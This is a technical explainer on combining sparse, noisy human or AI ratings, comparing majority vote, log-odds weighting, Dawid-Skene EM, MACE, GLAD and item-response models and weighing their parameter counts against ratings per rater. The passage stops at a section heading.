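# When richer rater-noise models hurt the aggregation of sparse human feedback

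## The problem of combining a few noisy ratings per item

Label aggregation is the statistical task of inferring one answer for each of many items from the judgements of several raters, some of whom are wrong. An item may be an image, a medical record, or a pair of AI-written answers from which raters pick the better one. A rater may be a person or a model. Machine learning depends heavily on such judgements. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the ImageNet dataset, which drove much of the progress in computer vision, has about 14 million annotations from some 25,000 online workers. It also notes that developers of large language models rely on crowdsourced labels to align their models.

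The simplest way to combine ratings is to count them. A noise model instead makes an explicit assumption about how ratings depart from the correct answer. It can give each rater a reliability, and some models also give each item a difficulty. The best-known model, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, estimates each rater's pattern of errors from the ratings alone. Extra parameters let a model describe raters more accurately, but with few ratings, the estimates of those parameters can be bad enough that counting does better.

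### The ratings table

The data form a table with one row per rater and one column per item. Zheng, Li and colleagues, in *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing*, give a small example in which three raters decide whether two product listings describe the same product:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Rater 2 | – | no | no | yes | yes | no |
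| Rater 3 | yes | no | no | no | no | yes |

The dash means that rater 2 skipped item 1, which leaves that item with one yes and one no. In real tables most cells are missing, because paying every rater to judge every item would cost too much. The correct answers are yes for items 1 and 6 and no for the rest, but whoever combines the ratings never sees these answers. Statisticians call such a hidden quantity latent, hence the term "latent truth".

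Majority vote takes the answer that most raters gave. Here it gets items 2 to 5 right, ties on item 1 and gets item 6 wrong, while rater 3 is right every time. The ratings give slight evidence of rater 3's accuracy. Leaving out the tied item, rater 3 agrees with the majority on four of five items, while each of the other two does so on three. Zheng and colleagues show that a method that weights raters by agreement, and then repeats the process, recovers all six answers. Weighting succeeds here, but its success depends on one extra agreement, and a careless rater could have had the same lead by luck.

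The existence of a latent truth is itself an assumption. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that questions of medical diagnosis, sentiment and artistic merit may have no objective answer. One workaround is to define the truth as whatever the majority of a very large crowd would say. A rater's "accuracy" then means agreement with that majority, which may not be what the user of the labels wants.

### Ratings per item and ratings per rater

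Two numbers describe how full the table is. Ratings per item, L, is how many raters judged each item. Ratings per rater, R, is how many items each rater judged. Counting the filled cells by column or by row gives the same total, so items × L = raters × R when both are averages. Four of the datasets that Zheng and colleagues tested look like this:

| Task | Items | Raters | Average L | Average R |
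|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching products | 8,315 | 176 | 3 | 142 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 1,000 | 85 | 20 | 235 |
| Relevance of documents | 20,232 | 766 | 4.9 | 129 |
| Adult content of websites | 11,040 | 825 | 8.4 | 112 |

The product data have only three votes per item (L), too few to tell us much about any one item, but many votes per rater (R) on average. By contrast, if 1,000 visitors to a website each judge 5 items out of 50, then L is 100 and R is 5. Counting votes is then enough to settle most items, but we can't learn much about any single visitor. We have to estimate a rater's reliability from that rater's row and an item's difficulty from that item's column, so knowing the total number of ratings, such as 25,000, isn't enough to tell whether either estimate is feasible.

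Averages can also mislead, because in all these datasets most raters judged few items and a few judged a great many. Even when the average R is 142, the table can contain almost no data on many of the raters.

R is also the cheaper number to raise. If every rating costs the same, hiring fewer raters and giving each a longer batch raises R at no extra cost. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2011) proves error bounds for its own algorithm that improve as R grows, though the gain is limited. R itself is limited by raters' patience and, on open platforms, by turnover.

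### What majority vote achieves

Suppose three raters judge a yes-or-no item, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. A majority vote is correct in both cases, so its accuracy is 78.4%, compared with 70% for a single rater. With five such raters, it rises to 83.7%. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that the accuracy of such a vote approaches 100% as the group grows, provided every member is right more than half the time.

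When raters are equally accurate and ties are broken at random, majority vote is no more accurate with an even number of raters than with one fewer, so adding a fourth rater to three doesn't help. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) found the same pattern in simulations where raters differed in accuracy. Majority vote was right 84.3% of the time with either three or four raters.

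### The best weights when accuracies are known

Majority vote treats all raters as equals. Suppose instead that someone knows each rater's accuracy p. A "yes" from a given rater is p/(1−p) times as likely if the truth is yes as it is if the truth is no. Independent raters' ratios multiply, and logarithms turn the product into a sum. So each vote should count with weight

w = ln(p/(1−p)),

the log-odds that the rater is right, and the answer with the larger total wins. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, set out this rule, and no other rule is right more often under its assumptions. A rater at 50% gets weight zero. A rater below 50% gets a negative weight, so the vote counts in reverse. Each weight depends only on that rater's own accuracy, whoever else is on the panel.

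The rule assumes that both answers are equally likely beforehand, which is easy to relax by shifting the threshold. It also assumes independence, which is harder to relax. Shapley and Grofman construct a group of three in which one member, nobody knows which, is always wrong, so a unanimous vote is certain to be mistaken.

If an expert has accuracy 0.9 and two weaker raters each have accuracy 0.6, majority vote is right 79.2% of the time. It is right when all three are right (0.324), when the expert and exactly one other are right (0.432), or when only the two weaker raters are right (0.036). The best rule weights each vote by the log-odds of the rater's accuracy, which gives 2.20 for the expert and 0.41 for each of the others. The weaker raters' combined weight is only 0.81, so they can never outvote the expert. The rule therefore always follows the expert and is right 90% of the time. The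 two methods differ only on the 18% of items where both weaker raters disagree with the expert, and the expert is right on four-fifths of those.

If three raters have accuracies of 0.75, 0.7 and 0.7, their weights are 1.10, 0.85 and 0.85, so any two raters outweigh the third. The best weighted vote is therefore majority vote, which has an accuracy of 80.5%. Knowing the raters' exact accuracies doesn't improve on this, and wrong weights can only lower it. For example, following the best rater alone would reduce accuracy to 75%.

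With three raters and positive weights, ignoring ties, there are only four possible rules: majority vote, or following one of the three raters. Weights matter only when they change which group wins, but small differences in accuracy can do that. Shapley and Grofman give an example in which the raters' accuracies are 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, and the best rule is to follow the third rater. If the first rater's accuracy is 0.65 instead, the best rule is majority vote. Choosing the wrong one of these two rules lowers accuracy by only 2.7 percentage points in the first case and 1.9 in the second.

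With a larger panel, the best rule can be a compromise between following one expert and taking a majority vote. If five raters have accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, the best rule follows the two experts when they agree and otherwise uses the majority vote of the other three. It is right 92.7% of the time, compared with 90% for following one expert and 87.7% for a majority vote of all five.

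Weighting raters can help even when the weights are inexact. Abramowitz and colleagues consider a panel of five raters with accuracies of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. Majority vote is correct 82% of the time on this panel, and the best rule 90%. Weights from a poor assessor, which rank the raters correctly but greatly understate the differences between them, still reach 89.8%. Across panels of five with accuracies spread evenly between 50% and 100%, such rough weights raised average accuracy from 89.7% to 93.6%. When most accuracies were close to 50%, average accuracy rose from 64.7% to 67.3%.

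### What estimation does to the weights

In practice, rater accuracies are unknown, so an analyst has to estimate them, either from gold items, whose answers are known in advance, or from how often raters agree with one another. The estimates overfit when they reflect chance patterns in the available ratings that don't hold for new items.

Suppose three raters each label ten gold items, and each rater's vote is weighted by ln((right + 1)/(wrong + 1)), where the added ones keep a perfect score from producing an infinite weight. If all three raters are actually right 70% of the time, the best rule is majority vote, which is correct 78.4% of the time. The estimated weights average only about 72% over all possible sets of scores. They reproduce majority vote in fewer than a third of cases. In most of the others, one rater scores high enough by luck to outweigh the other two combined, as happens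 with scores of nine, seven and six.

For raters with accuracies 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the same procedure is right about 87% of the time, compared with 79.2% for majority vote. Using ten gold items per rater therefore raises accuracy by about eight percentage points in this group and lowers it by about six in the other.

This is a trade-off between bias and variance. Bias is error that would remain however often one collected fresh data, and variance is error that comes from estimates changing from one sample to the next. Equal weights have no variance because they don't depend on the data, but they are biased whenever the raters differ, and in the second group that bias causes a large loss. Estimated weights reduce the bias but add variance, which shrinks as R grows. With 100 gold items per rater, the loss in the group of equal raters falls to well under a point.

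Better formulas reduce this tradeoff but don't remove it. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) proves that the weights with the added ones are the best possible on average if every accuracy from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. Three raters who are all 70% accurate are a very unusual draw from that range, so the guarantee did not help in their case. Without an assumption about how likely each accuracy is, no rule for turning test scores into weights is best for every set of raters.

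Berend and Kontorovich also simulated panels of five experts to compare raw log-odds weights, computed directly from test scores, with a cautious rule that weights each expert by estimated accuracy minus one half. The raw weights needed about 13 test items per expert to outperform the cautious rule in one set-up and about 60 in the other. Majority vote did poorly in both set-ups because the experts differed greatly in skill, so the result is stronger evidence against overconfident weights than for equal ones.

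Economists face the same tradeoff when they average forecasts. In what they call the forecast combination puzzle, weights estimated to be "optimal" often do worse than a simple average (*Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, 2017). The usual explanation is that the true best weights are close to equal, so estimating them offers little gain and introduces a lot of error. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes work in which the estimated weights were further from the true optimum than equal weights were. *Forecast combinations* (2022) adds that the largest gain possible in theory is often too small to offset the estimation error. The same mechanism applies to ratings, although the size of the effect does not carry over because forecasts are numbers and ratings are votes. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) points out that standard tests often cannot distinguish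 two weighting schemes built on the same forecasts, a practical problem that also applies to ratings.

Weighting can still help when raters have long records. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) tested 38 AI judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers with known winners, and used half the pairs to measure the judges. On the remaining pairs, log-odds weighting was right 73.9% of the time and majority vote 70.4%. On the larger RewardBench, with 104 judges and nearly 1,500 pairs for measuring them, the figures were 93.6% and 90.2%. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) reports gains even without gold items, in simulations with 200 items and judges of uneven quality, but those judges were independent by construction.

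How much accuracy an analyst can gain by weighting raters thus depends on how much the raters differ, while the error added by estimating the weights depends largely on how many ratings each rater gives. An analyst with three ratings per item, a few dozen per rater and no gold items must use the same sparse table to estimate both the raters' accuracies and how widely they vary. When does estimating the weights add more error than weighting removes?

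## How the noise models work, from Dawid-Skene to item difficulty

Every noise model has a formula for the probability that a particular rater gives a particular answer to an item, depending on the item's true answer. Once the formula's parameters have values, Bayes' rule turns an item's ratings into a probability that each answer is true. Some formulas need only one parameter per rater, while others also need several per item.

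Below, K is the number of possible answers, or classes, so K = 2 for a yes-or-no question. A parameter is free if the other parameters don't fix its value. For example, three probabilities that must sum to one contain two free parameters.

### One accuracy per rater

The one-coin model gives rater j a single accuracy, pⱼ, and spreads the rater's mistakes evenly over the wrong answers:

P(answer l when the truth is k) = pⱼ if l = k, and (1 − pⱼ)/(K − 1) if l ≠ k.

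The name comes from imagining a rater who tosses a biased coin to decide whether to be right. The model has one free parameter per rater, so unlike majority vote, it lets raters differ in accuracy. For yes-or-no items, the formula gives the log-odds weights that Shapley and Grofman derived. With more classes, the weight becomes ln(pⱼ(K − 1)/(1 − pⱼ)), so a rater who is right half the time on a five-way choice gets a weight of 1.39. The weight on that choice is zero only for a rater at 20%, the rate of blind guessing.

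### Estimating truths and accuracies together

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated the truths and the raters' accuracies when neither is known. They used the EM algorithm (expectation-maximisation), which they described as "slow but sure". It starts with a guess at the truths and estimates each rater's accuracy by counting how often their labels match that guess. It then uses Bayes' rule with those accuracies to update the guess, and repeats the two steps.

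Write yᵢⱼ for rater j's answer to item i, πₖ for the share of items whose truth is k, and qᵢ(k) for the current probability that the truth of item i is k. The E-step updates the truths:

qᵢ(k) = πₖ × ∏ⱼ P(yᵢⱼ when the truth is k), divided by the same expression summed over all K classes.

The product runs over the raters who judged item i. The M-step then updates the accuracies:

pⱼ = (1/Rⱼ) × Σᵢ qᵢ(yᵢⱼ).

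The sum runs over the Rⱼ items that rater j judged. If the current probability of "yes" on an item is 0.7, a rater who said "yes" gets credit for 0.7 of a correct answer. The M-step also resets πₖ to the average of qᵢ(k) over all items, unless the analyst has fixed the shares. In *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, Gao and Zhou (2016) write out both steps, each a line of arithmetic, for yes-or-no items with equal shares.

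In a small example, raters A, B and C each judge five yes-or-no items. They agree on items 1 and 2, C dissents on items 3 and 4, and B dissents on item 5. The starting guess uses vote shares, so the majority answer has probability 1 on items 1 and 2 and ⅔ on the rest. Each rater's estimated accuracy is the average probability of the answers they gave. A always sided with the majority, so A's estimate is (1 + 1 + ⅔ + ⅔ + ⅔)/5 = 0.80. B's estimate is 0.73 because B's answer on item 5 has a probability of only ⅓. C's is 0.67 because the same is true of C's answers on items 3 and 4.

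With those accuracies, the odds that a rater is right are 4 to 1 for A, 2.75 to 1 for B and 2 to 1 for C. The odds for the majority answer are the product of the odds of the raters who chose it, divided by the odds of any rater who didn't. On items 1 and 2 this gives 4 × 2.75 × 2 = 22 to 1, a probability of 0.96. On items 3 and 4 the odds are 4 × 2.75 ÷ 2 = 5.5 to 1, or 0.85, and on item 5, 4 × 2 ÷ 2.75 = 2.9 to 1, or 0.74. Scoring the raters against these new probabilities gives accuracies of 0.87 for A, 0.77 for B and 0.59 for C.

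| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer, items 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Majority answer, items 3 and 4 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Majority answer, item 5 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Accuracy of A | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Accuracy of B | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Accuracy of C | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

A's estimate keeps rising, passing 0.95 by the sixth round and approaching 1, while B's settles at 0.80 and C's at 0.60, which are their rates of agreement with A. A gave only five ratings. The estimates move this way because A's own answers help define the truths against which the algorithm scores A.

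The five labels stay the same throughout, but the raters' relative weights change. After round 1, B and C together outweigh A by 5.5 to 4. After round 2, A outweighs the two of them by 6.7 to 4.9. An analyst who applied the round 2 accuracies to a sixth item, where A disagreed with B and C, would overrule the majority because of a record that any decent rater could have had by luck.

An accuracy estimate that reaches exactly 0 or 1 stays there, as Gao and Zhou point out. A rater with accuracy 1 has infinite weight, so the inferred truths match that rater's answers, and the next M-step sets the accuracy to 1 again. Gao and Zhou prevent this by keeping every estimate a small distance from 0 and 1. A prior, meaning an assumption about which accuracies are plausible before seeing the data, has a similar effect.

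EM has two other weaknesses, whatever the noise model. First, each round raises the likelihood (the probability of the observed ratings under the model) or leaves it unchanged, but EM can stop at a local maximum that isn't the highest. A good starting point helps, and so do repeated starts. Second, when both answers are equally common, changing each accuracy p to 1 − p and flipping every yes-or-no truth leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the ratings alone don't show whether the crowd is mostly right or mostly wrong. Starting from the majority vote resolves this by assuming that the crowd is mostly right, which is the same assumption majority vote makes.

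### Separating spam from competent answers

Some paid online workers click the same button all day. A one-coin accuracy can record that such a rater is often wrong, but it can't record that the errors all land on one answer. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, built a model around this behaviour. In MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), a rater either copies the truth, with probability tⱼ, or spams, which means drawing an answer from a personal distribution gⱼ that ignores the item:

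P(answer l when the truth is k) = tⱼ + (1 − tⱼ)gⱼ(l) if l = k, and (1 − tⱼ)gⱼ(l) if l ≠ k.

Each rater has one trust parameter and K − 1 free parameters in gⱼ, for a total of K. Suppose a rater answers properly 60% of the time and otherwise clicks option 1 of five. Under this model, any answer other than 1 is certainly right, because the rater's mistakes are all 1s. A "1" is weak evidence, since it is right only 38% of the time if the five classes are equally common.

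Hovy and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption that raters are always right when they try is false. They accepted it to keep the model small, because a model with too many parameters can fit coincidental patterns when there are no known answers to train on. They ran EM from 100 random starting points and kept the solution with the highest likelihood.

### A confusion matrix per rater

Honest raters' errors follow patterns too. In *Learning from the Wisdom of Crowds by Minimax Entropy*, Zhou, Platt and colleagues had online workers identify the breed of dog in 807 photographs from four options. Shown a Norfolk terrier, the average worker was right 71% of the time, said "Norwich terrier" 27% of the time and named one of two large hounds less than 2% of the time. A one-coin model with the same accuracy would give each of the three wrong breeds just under 10%. Under that model, a vote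 for "Norwich" is equally likely whether the dog is a Norfolk terrier or an Irish wolfhound, but in these data it is about 50 times as likely for the Norfolk.

The Dawid-Skene model has room for such patterns because each rater gets a full confusion matrix:

P(answer l when the truth is k) = θⱼ(k, l).

Each row of the matrix corresponds to one possible true answer and sums to one, which leaves K − 1 free parameters in each of K rows, or K(K − 1) per rater. The M-step estimates θⱼ(k, l) by summing qᵢ(k) over the items to which rater j answered l, then dividing by the sum of qᵢ(k) over all the items rater j judged.

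Dawid and Skene designed the model for patient records, where different clinicians may record different answers and nobody has the true one. A single accuracy can be too crude for such data. For example, a doctor might spot 98% of ill patients but also call half of the healthy ones ill. If the two groups are equally large, the doctor's accuracy is 74%, and under the one-coin model either answer is evidence of 2.8 to 1 that it is correct. With the confusion matrix, the evidence is about 2 to 1 for an answer of "ill" and 25 to 1 for "healthy".

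The same matrix can identify a rater whose votes carry no information. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, consider one who answers "1" 90% of the time whatever the truth. The two rows of this rater's matrix are identical, so the vote cancels out of Bayes' rule. If 80% of the items belong to class 1, however, this rater is right 74% of the time, and a one-coin model using that accuracy would give the vote a weight of about 1.05.

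In another worked example, the model overrules the majority. Two raters answer "1" and a third answers "2". The first two wrongly answer "1" for 40% and 30% of the items in class 2, while the third wrongly answers "2" for only 10% of the items in class 1. Class 2 makes up 80% of all items, and the model gives this item an 89% probability of being in class 2. If the two classes were equally common, the probability would still be 66%.

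Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, describe a class-conditional model that falls between a single accuracy and a full confusion matrix. It gives each rater a separate accuracy for each true class and spreads the errors evenly over the other classes, which takes K parameters per rater. They present this model and the one-coin model as constrained versions of the full model, which they say "often leads to overfitting on small datasets".

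With two classes, the full matrix and MACE each have two free parameters per rater, and both can describe any rater whose accuracies on the two classes sum to at least 100%. With five classes, the full matrix needs 20 parameters per rater and MACE needs 5. With ten, the full matrix needs 90 and MACE needs 10.

### Item difficulty as a multiplier

In all the models so far, a rater is equally reliable on a sharp photograph and a blurred one of the same class. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, dropped that restriction with GLAD (Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties). It gives each rater an ability aⱼ and each item an ease eᵢ, which is the inverse of its difficulty:

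P(rater j is right on item i) = σ(aⱼ × eᵢ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5 and σ(2) = 0.88. The e in its formula is the usual constant 2.718, not the item's ease. Ability is negative for a rater who tends to give the wrong answer, but ease is always positive. A rater with ability 1 is right 95% of the time on an item with ease 3, and 55% of the time on one with ease 0.2. As an item gets harder, every rater's chance of being right approaches 50%.

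GLAD has one ability parameter per rater and one ease parameter per item. Its M-step has no closed-form solution, so the algorithm uses gradient ascent on the likelihood. Doubling every ability and halving every ease leaves the predictions unchanged, so priors on both sets of parameters fix the scale.

On a yes-or-no item with both answers equally likely beforehand, each vote has weight aⱼ × eᵢ, the rater's ability times the item's ease. The ease multiplies all the weights on that item by the same amount, so for given abilities it changes how confident the result is but not which side wins. Difficulty can affect the labels only through the estimates of ability, because a rater's answers on hard items count for less in those estimates. An analyst who wants labels but not probabilities therefore gets less from the difficulty parameters than their number suggests.

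Unlike Dawid-Skene, GLAD cannot describe the doctor who over-diagnoses. Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* that a rater in GLAD must be equally accurate on both classes of a yes-or-no task. For K classes, Lefort, Charlier and colleagues (2024), in *Peerannot*, use a version that spreads errors evenly over the wrong answers, as the one-coin model does. GLAD therefore extends the one-coin model rather than Dawid-Skene.

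### Item difficulty from test theory

Psychologists had been modelling ability and difficulty since at least the 1960s, under the name of item response theory. Their items were exam questions, so they had an answer key. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, fit the three standard models without one. They start from the majority vote and alternate between updating the truths and updating everything else. With dᵢ for the difficulty of item i, the chance that rater j is right is:

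- one-parameter model: σ(aⱼ − dᵢ)
- two-parameter model: σ(sᵢ(aⱼ − dᵢ))
- three-parameter model: cᵢ + (1 − cᵢ) × σ(sᵢ(aⱼ − dᵢ))

The names give the number of parameters per item, and each rater also has one ability parameter. The one-parameter version, also called the Rasch model, subtracts difficulty from ability, where GLAD multiplies ability by ease. On a yes-or-no item the weight of a vote is therefore aⱼ − dᵢ, so difficulty can change the winner. Suppose a rater with ability 2 disagrees with two raters of ability 0.8. At difficulty 0 the weights are 2 against 1.6, and the strong rater wins. On an easier item, at difficulty −1, they are 3 against 3.6, and the pair wins. This fits the intuition that expertise should matter more, relative to the number of votes, on harder items.

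A rater whose ability is below the item's difficulty is right less than half the time, even on a yes-or-no question. This is realistic for a trick question, which misleads raters, but not for a blurred photograph, where a rater who can't tell would guess and be right about half the time. In the three-parameter model, cᵢ is the minimum probability of a correct answer through guessing, and setting it to 0.5 would remove the problem for yes-or-no items.

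The parameter sᵢ, called discrimination, controls how much ability matters on an item. When it is large, strong raters are nearly always right and weak ones nearly always wrong, and when it is near zero, everyone's accuracy is close to 50%. Wullschleger and colleagues observe that GLAD's item parameter also changes the steepness of the curve without shifting it. GLAD is in effect a two-parameter model with every dᵢ fixed at zero, and high difficulty in GLAD is what a test designer would call poor discrimination.

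### Richer combinations

Several models combine confusion patterns with item effects. Singer and colleagues developed theirs with industrial inspection in mind, where defects are rare and some raters may be good only at the common class. For each class k, they give rater j an ability aⱼₖ and item i a difficulty dᵢₖ, so the chance of a right answer is σ(aⱼₖ − dᵢₖ). With K classes, the model has K parameters per rater and K per item.

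The minimax entropy model of Zhou and colleagues goes further and lets an item attract votes to a particular wrong answer. The name describes how they derive it. Among all the distributions of ratings that match each item's vote counts and each rater's pattern of confusions, they take the most random one, and then choose the truths that make it as little random as possible. The result has the form

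P(answer l when the truth is k) ∝ exp(τᵢ(l) + σⱼ(k, l)),

where τᵢ(l) is item i's pull towards answer l, and σⱼ(k, l), here a parameter and not the function above, is rater j's tendency to answer l when the truth is k. A photograph of a Norfolk terrier with its ears up, as a Norwich terrier's would be, could have a high pull towards "Norwich" for everyone who sees it. GLAD can make that photograph hard, but it can't represent the direction in which it misleads. Without the item terms, the model reduces to Dawid-Skene.

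As written, the model has K parameters per item and K² per rater. Some are redundant, because adding a constant to all of an item's pulls changes nothing, and without them the count is K − 1 per item and K(K − 1) per rater. Items usually get only a few labels each, so Zhou and colleagues didn't expect ordinary data to determine all of these parameters, and they added penalties that shrink them towards zero. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, by Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, includes a model of almost the same form, which subtracts a vector of difficulties for each item from a vector of abilities for each rater and true label, and uses priors to constrain it.

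Multidimensional models replace the single difficulty with a list of hidden features. One such model, which Zheng and colleagues call Multi, learns these features from the ratings alone and gives each rater a skill for each feature, plus a bias and a noise level. It can represent that one birdwatcher knows ducks and another knows warblers, which a model with a single ability per rater cannot. It handles only yes-or-no tasks, and even two features per item require 2,000 item parameters for 1,000 items.

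### What the models assume in common

All of these models assume that each item has one correct label, so they treat every disagreement as a rater's error. If a comment is offensive to some readers and harmless to others, the models rate the smaller group as inaccurate and give their votes less weight on every other item, including items that do have one correct label.

They also assume that raters' errors on an item are independent given its true label, which allows the E-step to multiply the raters' probabilities. GLAD and the item response models make a weaker assumption, that errors are independent given both the true label and the item's parameters.

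That difference matters whenever items vary in difficulty. Suppose three raters are each right 90% of the time on easy yes-or-no items and 50% on hard ones, with equal numbers of both. Each has an overall accuracy of 70%. A one-coin model with this accuracy predicts that all three will be wrong together on 0.3³ = 2.7% of items. The true rate is 6.3%, nearly all of it from the hard items. When the three agree, the model gives their answer a 93% probability of being correct, but they are right only 87% of the time. Passonneau and Carpenter describe a real project that marked names in text, where raters tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names and so made the same mistake more often than independent raters would.

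A difficulty parameter can account for this kind of dependence, but not for a habit that two particular raters share, such as the same misreading of the instructions. In that case the model counts one opinion twice, and because the two raters keep agreeing, EM also raises its estimates of their accuracy.

Shared errors also hurt majority vote, but it has no estimated weights for them to distort. Gao and Zhou construct a crowd mostly of spammers in which majority vote fails no matter how many raters join, while the error of the Dawid-Skene estimator shrinks exponentially. They also find that majority vote is robust to wrong assumptions in the noise model, while the Dawid-Skene estimator is sensitive to them.

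### Counting parameters against ratings

A dataset of 1,000 items with five classes, 100 raters and three ratings per item would contain 3,000 ratings, or 30 per rater on average. The table shows how many free parameters each model would have to estimate from those ratings. It includes one of the models that Paun and colleagues compare, a pooled model in which all raters share a single confusion matrix.

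| Model | Per rater | Per item | Total | Ratings per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| One shared confusion matrix | 20 for all raters | 0 | 20 | 150 |
| One-coin | 1 | 0 | 100 | 30 |
| MACE | 5 | 0 | 500 | 6 |
| Class-conditional | 5 | 0 | 500 | 6 |
| Dawid-Skene | 20 | 0 | 2,000 | 1.5 |
| GLAD | 1 | 1 | 1,100 | 2.7 |
| One-parameter item response | 1 | 1 | 1,100 | 2.7 |
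| Two-parameter item response | 1 | 2 | 2,100 | 1.4 |
| Three-parameter item response | 1 | 3 | 3,100 | 1.0 |
| Singer and colleagues' model | 5 | 5 | 5,500 | 0.5 |
| Minimax entropy | 20 | 4 | 6,000 | 0.5 |

The totals exclude the class shares, which add at most four parameters, and the 1,000 unknown true labels, which must be estimated from the same 3,000 ratings. They also aren't adjusted for a few redundancies, such as the scale in GLAD. A parameter with a strong prior counts as less than one free parameter, so the totals overstate the effective number of parameters in models that use such priors.

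Averages overstate how much data Dawid-Skene has for rare classes. If the five classes are equally common, a rater's 30 ratings give about six for each row of the confusion matrix, and each row has four free probabilities to estimate. If one class makes up 2% of items and raters get their items at random, more than half of the raters will never see that class. Their estimates in the row for that class will depend only on the starting values and the uncertainty about other items.

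It also matters whether a model's parameters describe raters or items. Suppose the project grows to 10,000 items with the same 100 raters and still three ratings per item. Dawid-Skene still has 2,000 parameters, now with 15 ratings for each. GLAD's total rises to 10,100 parameters, so it still has only about three ratings for each. Adding items improves the estimates of the raters, but in GLAD each new item also adds a difficulty parameter, with only three ratings from which to estimate it.

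## Deciding whether the data support a separate weight for each rater

Giving each rater a separate weight is the smallest step beyond majority vote, because it adds only one parameter per rater. The estimate of that parameter can still be badly wrong, because the rater may have given too few ratings, the rater's own votes may have influenced the answers used to grade them, or EM may get stuck at an extreme value. How serious these problems are depends mostly on L and R, which an analyst can calculate from the ratings table before fitting a model. In this section, we assume that items have two equally common answers, except where we discuss more classes. Several examples use the earlier dataset with 1,000 items, 100 raters and three ratings per item, where R is 30.

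### Too few ratings per rater

Suppose a rater with accuracy p judges R gold items. The share of right answers has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of √(p(1−p)/R). A small change in p changes the weight ln(p/(1−p)) by 1/(p(1−p)) times as much, so the standard error of the weight is about

1/√(R × p(1−p)).

A rater who is right 70% of the time should have a weight of 0.85. The standard error of the estimated weight is 0.69 at R = 10, 0.40 at R = 30 and 0.22 at R = 100. At R = 10, the range within one standard error of the true weight is 0.16 to 1.54. Those endpoints are the right weights for raters with accuracies of 54% and 82%.

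A rater's weight matters only relative to other raters' weights, and each estimated weight has some error. The correct weights for raters with accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7 differ by 0.54. For that difference to be twice its standard error, each of the two raters must judge about 150 gold items.

A confusion matrix has to divide the same ratings among its rows, one for each true class. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, prove that no method can make a row's mean squared error shrink faster than in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of items of that row's class the rater judged. In the earlier five-class example, n was only about six.

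### Grading raters against their own votes

Without gold items, the analyst grades raters against a consensus that includes their own votes. Suppose a rater who guesses at random joins two raters who are each right 70% of the time. Those two disagree on 42% of items, where the guesser's vote decides the majority and so always matches it. The guesser matches the majority on half of the remaining 58%, and therefore on 71% of all items.

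In the same position, a rater with accuracy 0.7 would agree with the majority 79% of the time, and one with accuracy 0.9 would agree 87% of the time. The gap between a guesser and an expert shrinks from 40 percentage points in accuracy to 16 in agreement, while the sampling error is nearly as large as before. With one rating per item, every rater always agrees with the majority. The distortion fades as L grows, and the guesser agrees with the majority 63% of the time with five ratings per item and 57% with nine.

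Repeated rounds of EM can then push in the opposite direction, as in the five-item example, where feedback exaggerated rater A's chance lead.

The algorithm of Karger and colleagues removes the direct form of this feedback. It codes "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1. It grades a rater on an item by adding up the other raters' votes on that item, each multiplied by the voter's current weight, and multiplying the total by the rater's own vote. A rater's weight is the sum of these grades, but when the algorithm uses the weight on an item, it leaves out that item's grade. Indirect feedback remains possible, since A's vote on one item can raise B's weight, and B's vote on another item can then raise A's. Such loops are common in a small table.

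### Estimates that reach 0 or 1

With few ratings per rater, estimates easily reach 0 or 1, and EM never moves them from those values. A rater with accuracy 0.7 gets five out of five gold items right 17% of the time. The same rater matches the majority vote of a three-person panel on all five items 31% of the time, a higher rate because the rater's own vote counts toward the majority.

If EM starts by treating the majority answers as certain, nearly a third of such raters immediately get accuracy 1 and infinite weight. Every item they judged then keeps its majority answer with a stated probability of 100%, regardless of the other raters' records. Starting from vote shares, as in the five-item example, prevents this at the first step, but accuracy estimates can still drift towards 1.

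Confusion matrices have many more entries that can be zero. Suppose a rater calls a terrier a hound 10% of the time and judges six terriers. There is a 53% chance that the rater makes no such mistake on those six. If the model treats the starting labels as certain and they contain no example of the mistake, it estimates the mistake's probability as zero. It can then never relabel a photograph as a terrier if this rater called it a hound, even if every other rater called it a terrier.

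The problem disappears with enough data. Gao and Zhou prove that EM gives the same labels with or without their limits on the estimates, under conditions that require a very large table and no rater whose true accuracy is too close to 0 or 1.

### What one, two or three ratings per item can reveal

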